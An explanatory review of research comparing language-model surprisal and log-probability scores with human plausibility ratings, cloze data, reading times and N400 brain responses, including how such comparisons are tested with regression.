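# Comparing language-model plausibility scores with human reading times and N400 responses

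## What are a language model's scores being compared with?

A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Psycholinguists compare these probabilities with measurements of people reading. Some are reading times, such as the number of milliseconds a reader spends on a word, and others are recordings of electrical activity at the scalp. The best-known electrical measure is the N400, a negative shift in voltage about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a word appears. It is smaller when the reader expects the word or when the word is related in meaning to its context. If a model's probabilities resemble human expectations, people should read the words it rates as improbable more slowly and show a larger N400 in response to them.

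### How a model scores a word

The simplest language models, called n-gram models, estimate a word's probability by counting phrases in a large collection of text. In *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*, Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026) illustrate the method with the phrase "cream and sugar". The model divides the number of times "cream and sugar" occurs by the number of times "cream and" occurs. If "cream and" occurs 1,000 times and "sugar" follows it 250 times, the model gives "sugar" a probability of 0.25.

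Models based on counting handle new phrases poorly. If "feed my iguana" never occurs in the collection, the model gives "iguana" a probability of zero or nearly zero after "feed my", even if "feed my snake" is common, because it stores nothing about the similarity of iguanas and snakes. These models also use little context, typically one to four words.

Neural language models largely avoid both problems. They represent each word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar settings end up with similar lists. The network combines the numbers for the preceding words through many layers of arithmetic and outputs a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Large language models, such as those in the GPT family, can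 use thousands or hundreds of thousands of preceding tokens.

Researchers rarely use the raw probability. They convert it to surprisal, the negative logarithm of the word's probability given the words before it:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ p(word | preceding words)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A word that is certain to come next has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a probability of 0.25 gives 2 bits and a probability of 0.001 gives about 10 bits. Much of the scale therefore covers words that hardly anyone would guess. A drop from 0.5 to 0.25 adds as much surprisal as a drop from 0.001 to 0.0005, although the first drop is 500 times larger as a difference in probability.

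### Surprisal as a theory of difficulty

Surprisal theory holds that a word's difficulty for a reader or listener is proportional to its surprisal, though researchers still dispute whether the relation is linear. The idea goes back to *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (Hale, 2001).

Hale used a parser, a program that tracks every grammatical analysis compatible with the words so far and gives each one a probability. A new word makes some analyses impossible, and Hale equated the reader's effort with the work of eliminating them. The main example was "the horse raced past the barn fell". This is a garden-path sentence, one whose opening suggests a structure that later words rule out. Most people take "raced" as the main verb and expect the sentence to end at "barn". When they reach "fell", they have to reinterpret the opening as "the horse that someone raced past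 the barn". Using a small grammar with rule frequencies from a sample of parsed text, Hale calculated a surprisal of 1 bit at "barn" and 5.9 bits at "fell", the word where people have difficulty.

Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, which appeared in a journal the following year, reached the same formula from another direction. Suppose a reader spreads belief over all the complete structures that the sentence might turn out to have. A new word eliminates some of them, and the reader rescales the rest so that their probabilities again add up to 1. Levy measured the size of this update by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

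D(new ‖ old) = Σ new(T) · log [new(T) / old(T)], summed over the structures T that survive

The ratio inside the logarithm is the same for every surviving structure. If the new word had a probability of 0.25, the probabilities of the surviving structures added up to 0.25 before the word appeared, so the reader multiplies each of them by four. The logarithm of four factors out of the sum and the remaining terms add up to 1, so the size of the update is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, which is the word's surprisal. The proof requires the context outside the sentence to stay fixed while the reader takes in the word.

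In surprisal theory, grammar and meaning affect processing difficulty only through the probabilities they produce, which is why Levy called surprisal a "causal bottleneck". Two models that assign the same probabilities therefore predict the same difficulty, even if they compute those probabilities differently. This is why researchers today can test the theory with a large language model instead of Hale's parser.

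Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, object that this convenience has blurred the distinction between surprisal, a number anyone can extract from a model, and surprisal theory, a claim about what happens in a reader's mind. They traced next-word probabilities through the layers of three models of similar size and found that the models reached their final values in quite different ways. Levy's argument still holds for prediction. But real models do not produce identical probabilities (the final values of two of the three correlated at 0.92), and a good match between one model's surprisal and human data does not show what kind of processing produced the human data.

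### Predictable, plausible and related words

A word can suit its context in several distinct ways. Predictability is how likely this particular word is to come next. Plausibility is how well the event or state the sentence describes fits what people know about the world. Semantic association is how closely the word is related in meaning to the words before it, whether or not it makes sense there.

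*Strong Prediction* (Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues, 2024) used sentence frames that show the difference, such as "On his vacation, he got some much needed…". Most people expect "rest". "Sun" is unexpected but sensible. "Airlines" makes no sense, though it is related to vacations. An ending such as "gravel" would be both senseless and unrelated. The experiment also included "relaxation", an unexpected ending close in meaning to "rest", because association with a word that the reader expects but doesn't see can also matter.

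In ordinary text, plausibility and predictability go together, since senseless words are nearly always unpredictable. *Explaining away the impossible* (Brockmeyer-Koch and Schimke, 2026) describes the usual way to separate them, which is to keep predictability very low and vary plausibility. After "Before entering the room, he knocked on the", nearly everyone expects "door". Neither "window" nor "straw" is likely, but only "window" makes sense, so the failed expectation of "door" can't easily explain a difference between the responses to those two words. The separation is imperfect because two words that nobody guesses can still differ greatly in probability.

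### Ratings and sentence completions

Nine human measures recur in this research.

| Measure | What researchers record | Unit | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility rating | A judgement of how much sense a sentence makes | Points on a scale | After the sentence, without time pressure |
| Cloze probability | The share of people who supply a given word | Proportion from 0 to 1 | At the gap, without time pressure |
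| Self-paced reading time | The time between two key presses | Milliseconds | While the word is on the screen |
| Maze time | The time a person takes to choose the right word of two | Milliseconds | From the appearance of the pair to the choice |
| First-pass reading time | The time the eyes spend on a word before first leaving it | Milliseconds | From first landing to first exit |
| Backward eye movements | The share of first exits that lead to earlier text | Proportion from 0 to 1 | At the first exit |
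| Go-past time | The time until the eyes move beyond the word, rereading included | Milliseconds | From first landing to moving past |
| N400 | The size of a negative voltage shift | Microvolts | About 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word appears |
| P600 | The size of a positive voltage shift | Microvolts | From about 600 milliseconds after the word appears |

Plausibility ratings are the most direct of these measures. Participants read a whole sentence and judge, perhaps on a scale from 1 to 7, how well it fits their knowledge of the world. They have time to reflect, so the rating is a considered judgment of the sentence. It doesn't show when a reader noticed that something was wrong.

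In the cloze task, participants see the beginning of a sentence and continue it with the first word that comes to mind. If 30 of 40 people write "rest", its cloze probability is 0.75. This measures human expectation without a computer model, but Wong, Reichle and Veldre (2024), in *Prediction in reading*, doubt that it captures what people predict while they read. Participants can think about their answers, whereas a reader's eyes typically rest on a word for only 200 to 250 milliseconds. The task also requires people to produce a word, and words that come easily to mind are not always easy to recognise.

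Cloze also cannot rank rare words, because participants almost never produce them. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, ask how much more predictable "banana" is than "cassowary" after "I purchased a". With 40 participants, the smallest possible score above zero is 1 in 40, or 5.3 bits of surprisal. If two words have true probabilities of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, almost certainly none of the 40 will write either one, so both will score zero even though their surprisals differ by 6.6 bits. Even ten million participants would produce the rarer word only about once. Oh and Linzen conclude that comparing two such words reliably would take many millions of people.

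This affects much ordinary text. Brothers, Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple predictions during language comprehension*, cite a study by Luke and Christianson, who asked readers to guess every word in a set of ordinary passages. Content words had an average cloze probability of 13%, and about a fifth of all words matched nobody's guess. A language model gives each of those words its own probability, but whether it ranks them as people would is harder to establish because there are no human guesses to compare with. When Buxó-Lugo and colleagues compared model probabilities with people's completions of 3,085 sentences, the best rank correlation with cloze probability was 0.45. Agreement was weaker for the less common completions, possibly in part because so few people had supplied them.

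### Reading times

Self-paced reading is cheap and works over the internet. *STRUCTURALCOST* (2026), a dataset, uses the standard procedure, in which participants read sentences one word at a time and press a key to bring up the next word. The computer logs the time between presses, and a longer interval suggests a harder word.

People get into a rhythm and often press the key before they have finished processing a word, so the delay shows up on the next word or the one after it. Psycholinguists call this spillover. *To Words and Beyond* (2026) attributes it to rapid key presses and the lag between reading a word and moving a finger. If "airlines" came in the middle of a sentence, its reading time might look almost normal, while people read the following word more slowly. Researchers therefore also examine the words after the critical one, and they include the surprisal of earlier words when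 they analyse each reading time. Looking only at the critical word can miss an effect entirely. Brockmeyer-Koch and Schimke describe a self-paced reading study by Haeuser and Kray in which implausible words slowed readers more than unexpected but plausible ones did, but only in the segment after the word.

In the Maze task, participants see two words at each step and pick the one that continues the sentence. After "he got some much needed", for example, they might choose between "rest" and "although". Choosing reliably requires relating the words to what came before, so participants can't easily hurry on, and difficulty shows up at the word that causes it. Boyce and Levy (2023), in *A-maze of Natural Stories*, extended the method from single sentences to whole stories and found that response times depended closely on the current word and little on earlier ones. Participants who chose wrongly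 had to try again. *Revenge of the Fallen?* (2024), which reanalyses the data, excludes words where the first choice was wrong, as well as responses faster than 100 milliseconds or slower than 5,000.

The task is artificial, since people don't normally read by rejecting a wrong word at every step. The recorded time also includes the time taken to make that decision. The wrong words must also be chosen carefully. *Revisiting Real-Time Digging-In Effects* (2026) used a language model to generate words that would not fit the context. A language model therefore helps to build one of the human tests, although it supplies only the words that participants should reject.

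Eye tracking comes closest to normal reading. The whole sentence is on the screen, and a camera follows the reader's eyes as they move in jumps and pause on words between jumps. Readers are more likely to skip predictable words, and a skipped word has no first-pass reading time.

Suppose that the sentence continues beyond "airlines", and that a reader looks at that word for 240 milliseconds, shifts slightly within it and looks for another 180. The first-pass reading time, also called gaze duration, is 420 milliseconds. The eyes then jump back to "vacation" for 210 milliseconds, move to "needed" for 190, return to "airlines" for 160 and go on to the rest of the sentence. Psychologists call the first move out of "airlines" a regression because it goes backward; the term is unrelated to statistical regression. The go-past time runs from when the eyes first land on "airlines" until they move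 beyond it, which is 420 + 210 + 190 + 160 = 980 milliseconds.

These measures can reflect different kinds of difficulty. Researchers usually associate first-pass time with recognising a word, and backward movements with a failure to fit it into the sentence. A self-paced reading time cannot separate the two, because the reader cannot look back and every delay lengthens the same interval between key presses. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) used recordings from 368 readers. They analysed first passes that ended in a forward jump separately from those that ended in a backward one, to avoid averaging smooth reading with interrupted reading.

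### Brain responses

Electrodes on the scalp pick up voltage changes from the brain only when very many neurons are active together, on the order of ten million according to Michaelov and colleagues. The response to one word is small compared with the brain's other activity, so researchers combine recordings from many sentences and many people. Participants usually have no task other than reading.

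The N400 first appeared in an experiment with sentences such as "He takes his coffee with cream and dog", where "dog" produced a larger negative shift than "sugar" did. Later work showed that sensible words also produce an N400, which grows as they become less predictable. Association between words can shrink the N400 even when the sentence is false or makes no sense. Michaelov and colleagues describe an early study in which "bird" produced equally small responses in "a robin is a bird" and "a robin is not a bird", while "vehicle" produced larger ones in both kinds of sentence. A small N400 therefore doesn't prove that a sentence makes sense. Many researchers interpret the response as the effort of retrieving a word's meaning from memory, which is easier when the context has already activated part of that meaning.

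The P600 comes later than the N400 and is positive instead of negative. Researchers first linked it to grammatical problems, and many now also link it to attempts to repair a sentence that doesn't make sense. Quante, Bölte and Zwitserlood (2018), in *Dissociating predictability, plausibility and possibility of sentence continuations in reading*, use location on the scalp to distinguish two late positive shifts found in earlier work: one toward the front after plausible but unexpected words, and the P600, toward the back, after implausible words.

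Most of these experiments show words one at a time in the middle of the screen, at a fixed pace of 400 to 1,000 milliseconds each. In normal reading, the eyes have usually moved on before the N400 to a word peaks, so the responses to neighbouring words overlap. The fixed pace spreads these responses out and lets participants keep their eyes still, which matters because eye movements and blinks also create voltages.

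Wong and colleagues note that when words are shown one at a time, participants cannot skip a word, reread one or preview the next, and the slow pace may encourage them to guess ahead deliberately. Some laboratories now record eye movements and brain activity together during natural reading. They still find a smaller N400 for predictable words, so the basic effect is evidently not a product of word-by-word presentation, although brain responses to successive words again overlap. Such joint recordings remain uncommon. In most comparisons, the reading times and the N400 data come from different people who read in different ways, which may partly explain disagreements between the two measures.

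### Why make the comparison?

Researchers compare model scores with human responses partly to learn about people. Because a model can score any word in any text, they can test theories of reading on whole stories without first collecting thousands of sentence completions. They can also use surprisal to rule out a rival explanation. Trott and colleagues imagine an experiment in which people read descriptions of physically plausible events faster than descriptions of implausible ones. The difference could mean that understanding language depends on experience of the physical world, but it could also arise because the plausible descriptions contain more predictable words. If it disappears once the researchers account for surprisal, patterns in language alone could explain it.

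The other reason is to learn about models. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) compared 21 models with 15 sets of human data, covering self-paced reading, eye tracking, the Maze task and the N400, to find which models, and which layers within them, produce the most human-like surprisal. Other evaluations are narrower, such as *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans* (2021), which collected Maze times to compare with the models' behaviour. In this kind of work, predicting text more accurately is not necessarily better. Oh and Linzen point out that current models guess the next word far more accurately than people do, which is useful in most applications but a defect in a model of a human reader.

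Researchers who use a model to test whether surprisal drives reading times or the N400 have to assume that the model's probabilities are close to readers' own. Researchers who use human data to judge a model are testing that assumption, but they have to assume that surprisal does drive those responses. When the model's scores don't match the human data, either assumption could be wrong. Timkey and colleagues tried to narrow the possibilities by testing 409 sets of surprisal estimates from six families of models, so that a failure common to all of them would be hard to blame on the quirks of any one.

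## Is a language model's probability a measure of plausibility?

A language model's probabilities estimate how likely a text is, which can differ from how plausible the events it describes are. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) defines plausibility by how likely an event is to occur, not by how often people write about it. For example, something that breathes is more likely to be a dentist than a thought. Many plausible events are never written about. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) point out in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* that people mostly report what is new or surprising and leave out what everyone knows. A model could therefore predict text perfectly and still give a distorted picture of what usually happens. Whether its probabilities are a good enough measure of plausibility in practice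 depends partly on how researchers turn them into a score.

### Summing, comparing and asking

The simplest score is the log-probability of the whole sentence, which a researcher gets by adding up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

log P(sentence) = log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A sentence's log probability is its total surprisal with a minus sign, so scores closer to zero mean more probable sentences. No word's log probability can be above zero, so extra words can only lower the total. Ten words with a probability of 0.1 each give about −33 bits and twenty such words give about −66, whatever the sentences are about. Some researchers, including Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, divide the total by the number of tokens. That corrects for length but not for rare words or unusual phrasing.

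Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a formal account of what goes into the total. In their framework a writer first has a message m and then puts it into words, either correctly or with a grammatical error (g). The probability of a string s adds up all the ways it could have come about:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m), summed over messages m and both values of g

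P(m) is the probability that someone would want to express the message m, not the probability that the event it describes happens. "He went to the store" is more probable than "Cordelia went to the store" because people say far more about unnamed men than about anyone called Cordelia, although the two events are equally plausible. A common message can also outweigh a grammatical error. GPT-2 gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom write about several moons.

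A sentence can have a low summed log-probability for many reasons. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) computed these sums from eight models for sentences that were ungrammatical, odd in meaning, odd in context or merely infrequent. They concluded that the sums are not a reliable guide to grammaticality.

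A high total probability can mislead too. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) altered ordinary sentences word by word until two models ranked them differently. They then asked 100 people which sentence of a pair they would be more likely to encounter. GPT-2 predicted people's choices best of the nine early models tested, but it gave a higher probability to "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" than to "You can reach his stories on an instant". All ten people who saw that pair chose the second sentence. Both sentences have eight words, so length can't explain GPT-2's ranking.

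The usual remedy is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ as little as possible. "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle" share their first four words, so the surprisals of those words cancel out and the comparison depends only on the surprisals of "award" and "battle". Those two words may still differ in frequency. Swapping the nouns, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", removes that difference because both sentences contain the same words. However, a minimal pair only ranks two sentences against each other, so researchers can't use it to determine whether either one is plausible.

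A researcher can also ask the model directly for a choice between two sentences, a yes or no, or a rating from 1 to 7. This is the closest match to what human participants do, and it is the only method available when a company doesn't release its model's probabilities. But the model has to handle the question as well as the sentence. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could have learned the same grammar as any other model and still fail when asked whether a sentence is grammatical. A model that had never encountered the word "plausible" could fail at questions about plausibility for the same reason.

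### How well the scores match human ratings

Kauf and colleagues compared log-probabilities with prompts as measures of plausibility. They tested three models with 7 billion parameters each, Mistral, Falcon and MPT, in both a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. People had already rated every sentence on a seven-point scale. A model got a pair of sentences right if it gave the plausible one the higher total log-probability, so guessing would yield 50%.

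| Type of implausible sentence | Example | Six model versions, log-probability | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible, nouns swapped | "The laptop bought the teacher" | 93–97% | 100% |
| Unlikely, one noun replaced | "The actor won the battle" | 91–93% | 99% |
| Unlikely, nouns swapped | "The boy tutored the nanny" | 71–82% | 95% |

Prompts gave much less consistent results. Falcon and MPT performed at chance on all four prompts. On the hardest pairs, instruction-tuned Mistral scored 84% when the prompt asked which of two sentences was more plausible, compared with 73% using its log-probabilities. When the prompt instead defined plausibility and asked for a yes or no about one sentence, accuracy fell to 50%. Instruction tuning did little to improve log-probability scores, and it lowered Mistral's score on those same pairs from 82% to 73%.

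In a second experiment, with 100 items, the preceding sentence determined whether the next one made sense. "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" is odd on its own but fine after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween." Kauf and colleagues checked whether a helpful context raised the probability more than an unhelpful one did. The models passed on 90% to 99% of items when only the critical word ("beak" in this example) was scored, but on 76% to 84% when the whole sentence was scored. Summing over the sentence hides part of the effect because the models adjust quickly after the critical word, and later words are sometimes more probable in the unhelpful context than in the helpful one.

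Before an experiment, psycholinguists usually pay people to rate the sentences, so that they can discard implausible ones and make sure that the sentences they compare are equally plausible. *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2024) tests whether a model could do this job. Amouyal and colleagues collected 20 ratings per sentence from each of a range of models, for four sets of sentences that people had also rated.

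GPT-4, then among the strongest models available, correlated with the average human ratings at 0.78 to 0.92 when the prompt included examples similar to the test sentences. The ceiling, measured by correlating one half of the human raters with the other, was not much higher, at 0.87 to 0.94. Other models did well on common sentence structures but much worse on rare ones such as "The park ranger documented which hunter the eagle had shot".

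These correlations were good enough for discarding implausible sentences but not for matching, for instance checking that "The nurse fetched the patient" and "The nurse fetched the intern" are equally plausible. A high correlation shows that the ratings put a whole set in roughly the right order, but they can still get small differences between similarly plausible sentences wrong.

*Unpredictable But Expected* (Liu, Oh and Demberg, 2026) repeated the log-probability test of Kauf and colleagues on newer models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5. It used contrasts such as digging a hole with a shovel or with a fork, and all four models got every pair right. This is better than the 2024 result, but the sets of sentences were small (at most 25 for each type of context) and the contrasts were fairly obvious, so it doesn't show that pairs like the nanny and the boy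 have become easy for models.

The closest successor to Amouyal and colleagues' work on ratings is by Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026), in *STRIVE*. Their sentences come in sets of four that differ only in who performs the action. In one set, a goalie, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina catches a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field, in order from clearly plausible to clearly implausible. Eight undergraduate researchers in psycholinguistics judged 120 such sentences. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed a statistical test of whether a model agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. But the best model was only 57% accurate on sentences like the hockey-player one, which are implausible but not absurd.

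Fine distinctions in plausibility have remained difficult for language models since GPT-4. Part of the difficulty may come from the human judgments, because people also disagreed most about sentences near the boundary between plausible and implausible, which leaves no clear consensus for a model to match.

### Telling the unlikely from the impossible

Most of these tests include one typical event, such as an actor winning an award. The word for a typical event also tends to be frequent and related to its context, so a model can prefer the right sentence for several reasons at once. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, separated these reasons with sets of sentences that differ in the last word. One set begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and continues with one of five words:

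- "doctor", which is typical
- "patient", which is unusual but possible, and related to the context
- "guest", which is unusual but possible, and unrelated
- "medication", which is impossible but related
- "stamp", which is impossible and unrelated

The last two are impossible because lifeless things don't discover anything. For each comparison, the researchers used 154 English sentence pairs, and for most comparisons they also used 57 Mandarin pairs. They counted how often a base model gave the possible sentence the higher probability.

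When the possible ending was "doctor", the 35 models usually gave the possible sentence the higher probability, though less often when the alternative was "medication" than when it was "stamp". When the endings were "guest" and "medication", every model tested performed at or below chance, giving the higher probability at least half the time to the sentence in which a medicine discovers the cure. The results in Mandarin were similar. People who had rated the English sentences for an earlier experiment found the impossible ones clearly less plausible.

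In further analysis of the English pairs, association and typicality each affected the models' accuracy when the other was held constant. Word frequency also affected accuracy, which was higher when the possible word was common and lower when the impossible word was common. Frequency is therefore a confound in minimal pairs that replace one word with another.

The study tested the effects of size and training using Pythia, a family of models whose developers published snapshots taken throughout training. The models tested ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. On the easier comparisons, the models generally improved with training, and the larger ones finished best. On "guest" against "medication", no model rose above chance at any point, and the larger ones, if anything, got worse. The study covers only one kind of impossibility, in which an object does something only a living being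 can do, and its sets of sentences are small.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, reached a more favourable result. They wrote 70 event descriptions, each with a probable, an improbable, an impossible and an inconceivable ending. An impossible event breaks a law of nature, while an inconceivable one is something no one could picture in any world. A group of 149 people sorted the descriptions into the four categories, with the inconceivable category labelled "nonsense", and another 50 people rated how likely each event was.

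| Category | "Chilling a drink using…" | Sorted as the researchers intended | Mean likelihood rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | fire | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

The researchers then calculated the mean surprisal per token of each ending in five models from the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 124 million to 70 billion parameters. In all five, it rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings. Frequency can't explain this, since the inconceivable endings were the most common of the four in ordinary text, which should have lowered their surprisal. Phrase counts alone don't explain it either, since an n-gram model based on 2.6 trillion tokens failed to separate the categories.

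People could usually tell the impossible from the inconceivable, but their likelihood ratings for the two were statistically indistinguishable. The models' surprisal did differ between them, so a mismatch between surprisal and plausibility ratings does not always indicate an error in the model.

The two studies can both be right. Hu, Sosa and Ullman did not set association against possibility, and "snow" is surely closer in meaning to chilling a drink than "yesterday" is. Their n-gram comparison rules out counts of exact phrases but not looser associations of this kind, which may have produced part of the ordering. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, for their part, chose words that pull in opposite directions, which is uncommon in ordinary text. Taken together, the results suggest that probability follows plausibility well when association and frequency favour the sensible word, and can fail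 badly when they don't. (Association also lowers surprisal for senseless words in the sentences used to study the N400.)

### Missing knowledge or a poor window?

A model that gives "medication" a higher probability than "guest" may not have learned that medicines can't make discoveries, or it may contain that information but have next-word probabilities that don't reflect it. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (*Is This Just Fantasy?*, 2025) tried to decide between these explanations by looking inside the models.

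Lepori and colleagues worked with hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network's layers compute for each token. They gave the models sentence pairs from *Shades of Zero*, such as one about baking a cake inside an oven and one about baking it inside a freezer. They recorded the hidden state at the final full stop of each sentence, subtracted one from the other and averaged the differences over all the pairs:

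v = average of [h(probable sentence) − h(impossible sentence)]

The result, v, is a direction in the space of hidden states. To classify a new pair of sentences, they multiplied each sentence's hidden state by v, number by number, and added the products. They counted the sentence with the larger sum as more probable. They built a separate direction for each pair of categories and tested it on sentences from other experiments.

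In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method matched or beat sentence probability for every pair of categories tested. It also worked on pairs from the same set that models had failed on in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, such as research funded by a traveler or by a microscope. Lepori and colleagues write that probability estimates were "systematically misled" on those pairs.

Hidden states also predicted people's judgments more closely than sentence probabilities did. Only 5% of people said that someone could "clean a cloud". A statistical model based on hidden states from Google's Gemma-2-9B estimated 9%, while one based on the same network's sentence probabilities estimated 57%. For "stay awake for 5 years", which 5% of people also considered possible, the estimates were 25% and 60%. In language models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, the advantage of hidden states largely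 disappeared, and probability was better for distinguishing probable events from inconceivable ones.

This supports the view that probability is a poor measure of what larger models have learned. But the researchers supplied the labels, and a direction that separates labelled sentences may play no part in what the network does. To check, they added the directions to a model's hidden states while it was generating text. Asked to continue "Someone fed the child with a", Gemma-2-2B normally produced "spoon" or "bottle of milk". When they steered it toward impossible continuations, it produced "new song" and "video game". The effect was uneven, and Lepori and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

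Wang and colleagues found something similar for grammar. They damaged copies of 50,000 sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, then trained a simple classifier to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the model's hidden states. The classifier beat sentence probability on standard tests of grammaticality but did worse on pairs that differed only in plausibility. Hidden states evidently represent grammar and plausibility separately to some degree, whereas a sentence's probability combines them.

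Timing may explain part of the gap. A model computes the probability of "medication" before processing that word, but Lepori and colleagues read the hidden state after the full stop. The network may encode that an event is impossible only after processing the whole sentence. People also rate plausibility after reading the whole sentence, so their ratings are arguably closer to that hidden state than to the word's probability.

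Liu and colleagues describe a case in which knowledge alone could not make probability and plausibility agree. Suppose a text introduces Mary as someone who never does things the way you'd expect, then says she was digging a hole with a fork. In that context "fork" suits the story better than "shovel", and in earlier experiments people tended to read the end of such sentences faster when the tool was the odd one. But many other odd tools would also fit, and each can have only a small share of the probability, so even a model that fully expected something strange would not necessarily rank "fork" first. In all nine models tested, the usual word remained more probable on average.

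When the researchers asked GPT-5 and two Qwen models to reason about the context and then rate how expected the word was, the models rated the fork as more expected. So the 2024 finding that log-probabilities are more dependable than prompts doesn't hold for reasoning models on this task. The models' answers still depended on obvious cues. When grammar was the only cue that something unusual was coming, as in "What she was digging the hole with was a…", the models concluded in 88% of their reasoning summaries that the odd word didn't fit.

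*Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) used Turkish sentences in which a description could apply to either of two nouns and world knowledge favoured one of them. People's choices under time pressure followed plausibility, but the models' choices did not reliably follow it. The experiment measured the models only through log-probabilities, so it can't show whether they lacked the relevant knowledge or failed to express it in their output.

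For simple facts, such as that objects don't discover cures, the evidence from larger models favours the explanation that models have the knowledge but their output probabilities reflect it poorly. That doesn't make surprisal a good stand-in for plausibility, because surprisal is calculated from those probabilities alone. If a model gives "medication" a higher probability than "guest", surprisal theory predicts that people will read "medication" more easily, whatever the model's hidden states contain.

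## How is a model's score tested against human data?

"Medication" has twice as many letters as "guest", so people may read it more slowly regardless of the probabilities a language model gives the two words. People also read common words faster than rare ones, and a difficult word can slow them down on the next word. To separate surprisal from these other influences, researchers fit two regressions to the same human data, one without surprisal and one with it, and compare how well they predict the data.

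### The two regressions

The researcher first runs the text through the model and records the surprisal of each word. If the model splits a word into several tokens, the researcher adds up their surprisals. The next step is a baseline regression, an equation that predicts each reading time as a weighted sum of simple properties of the words:

time = β₀ + β₁·length + β₂·frequency + β₃·position + β₄·previous length + β₅·previous frequency + error

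Position is the word's place in the sentence, and the terms for the previous word allow for spillover. The second regression adds surprisal, for the current word and usually for earlier ones too:

time = (all the terms above) + γ₀·surprisal + γ₁·previous surprisal + error

Fitting the regression means choosing the weights that make the observed times as probable as possible. If γ₀ is 4, each extra bit of a word's surprisal is associated with 4 more milliseconds of reading time on that word. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) includes one previous word in the regression, and *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) includes two. Many researchers fit a mixed-effects regression, which also gives each reader their own average speed and sometimes their own sensitivity to surprisal.

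For the N400, the regression predicts a voltage instead of a time, usually for one critical word per sentence. Michaelov and Bergen (2024), in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude*, reanalysed six sets of recordings. For five of them, they predicted the average voltage from 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word, at four electrodes over the centre and back of the head. Their controls for these five sets included the voltage just before the word appeared, the word's frequency and how concrete its meaning was.

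### What the gain measures

Each regression predicts a typical time for a word and a spread around it, so it assigns a probability density to the time that the reader actually took. The logarithms of these densities add up to the regression's log-likelihood. The usual measure of fit is the gain in log-likelihood from adding surprisal:

gain = Σ [log p(observed time, with surprisal) − log p(observed time, without surprisal)]

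In an invented example, a reader spends 340 milliseconds on a word, where the baseline predicts 300 and the regression with surprisal predicts 320. In both, actual times are normally distributed around the prediction with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. The gain for this word is (40² − 20²) / (2 × 100²), or 0.06, which makes the observed time about 6% more probable with surprisal than without it. For some other words, the regression with surprisal will predict worse than the baseline, and the gain will be negative. Researchers report the total or the average over all words.

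Adding any variable, even random numbers, tends to improve the fit to the data used for fitting. To guard against this, *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* divides the data into ten parts, fits the regressions to nine of them and measures the gain on the tenth, repeating this until each part has served as the test. Michaelov and Bergen instead use AIC (Akaike's Information Criterion), which penalises extra parameters:

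AIC = 2 × (number of parameters) − 2 × log-likelihood

A lower AIC is better, and by convention a difference of 4 or more counts as substantial.

The gain measures how much surprisal improves prediction, not how much it slows readers down. In the three studies below, which are also invented, surprisal has a standard deviation of 3 bits after allowing for the control variables, and the average gain is ½ ln(1 + (3 × effect per bit)² / scatter²).

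| Invented study | Effect per bit | Unexplained scatter | Observations | Average gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 ms | 100 ms | 10,000 | 0.007 | 71 |
| B | 2 ms | 50 ms | 10,000 | 0.007 | 71 |
| C | 4 ms | 100 ms | 1,000 | 0.007 | 7 |

Surprisal slows readers twice as much in study A as in study B, but the gains are identical because B's data are less noisy. The effect is the same size in studies A and C, but A's total gain is ten times larger because A has ten times as many observations.

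The problem is just as large in real data. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, tested one 1.4-billion-parameter model on several collections of Chinese eye-tracking data. For total reading time, the model's average gain late in training was 2,642 in a collection with about 348,000 observations and 28 in one with about 27,000. The first gain is more than 90 times the second, but only about 7 times as large per observation. Zhu and colleagues therefore compare gains only within a collection.

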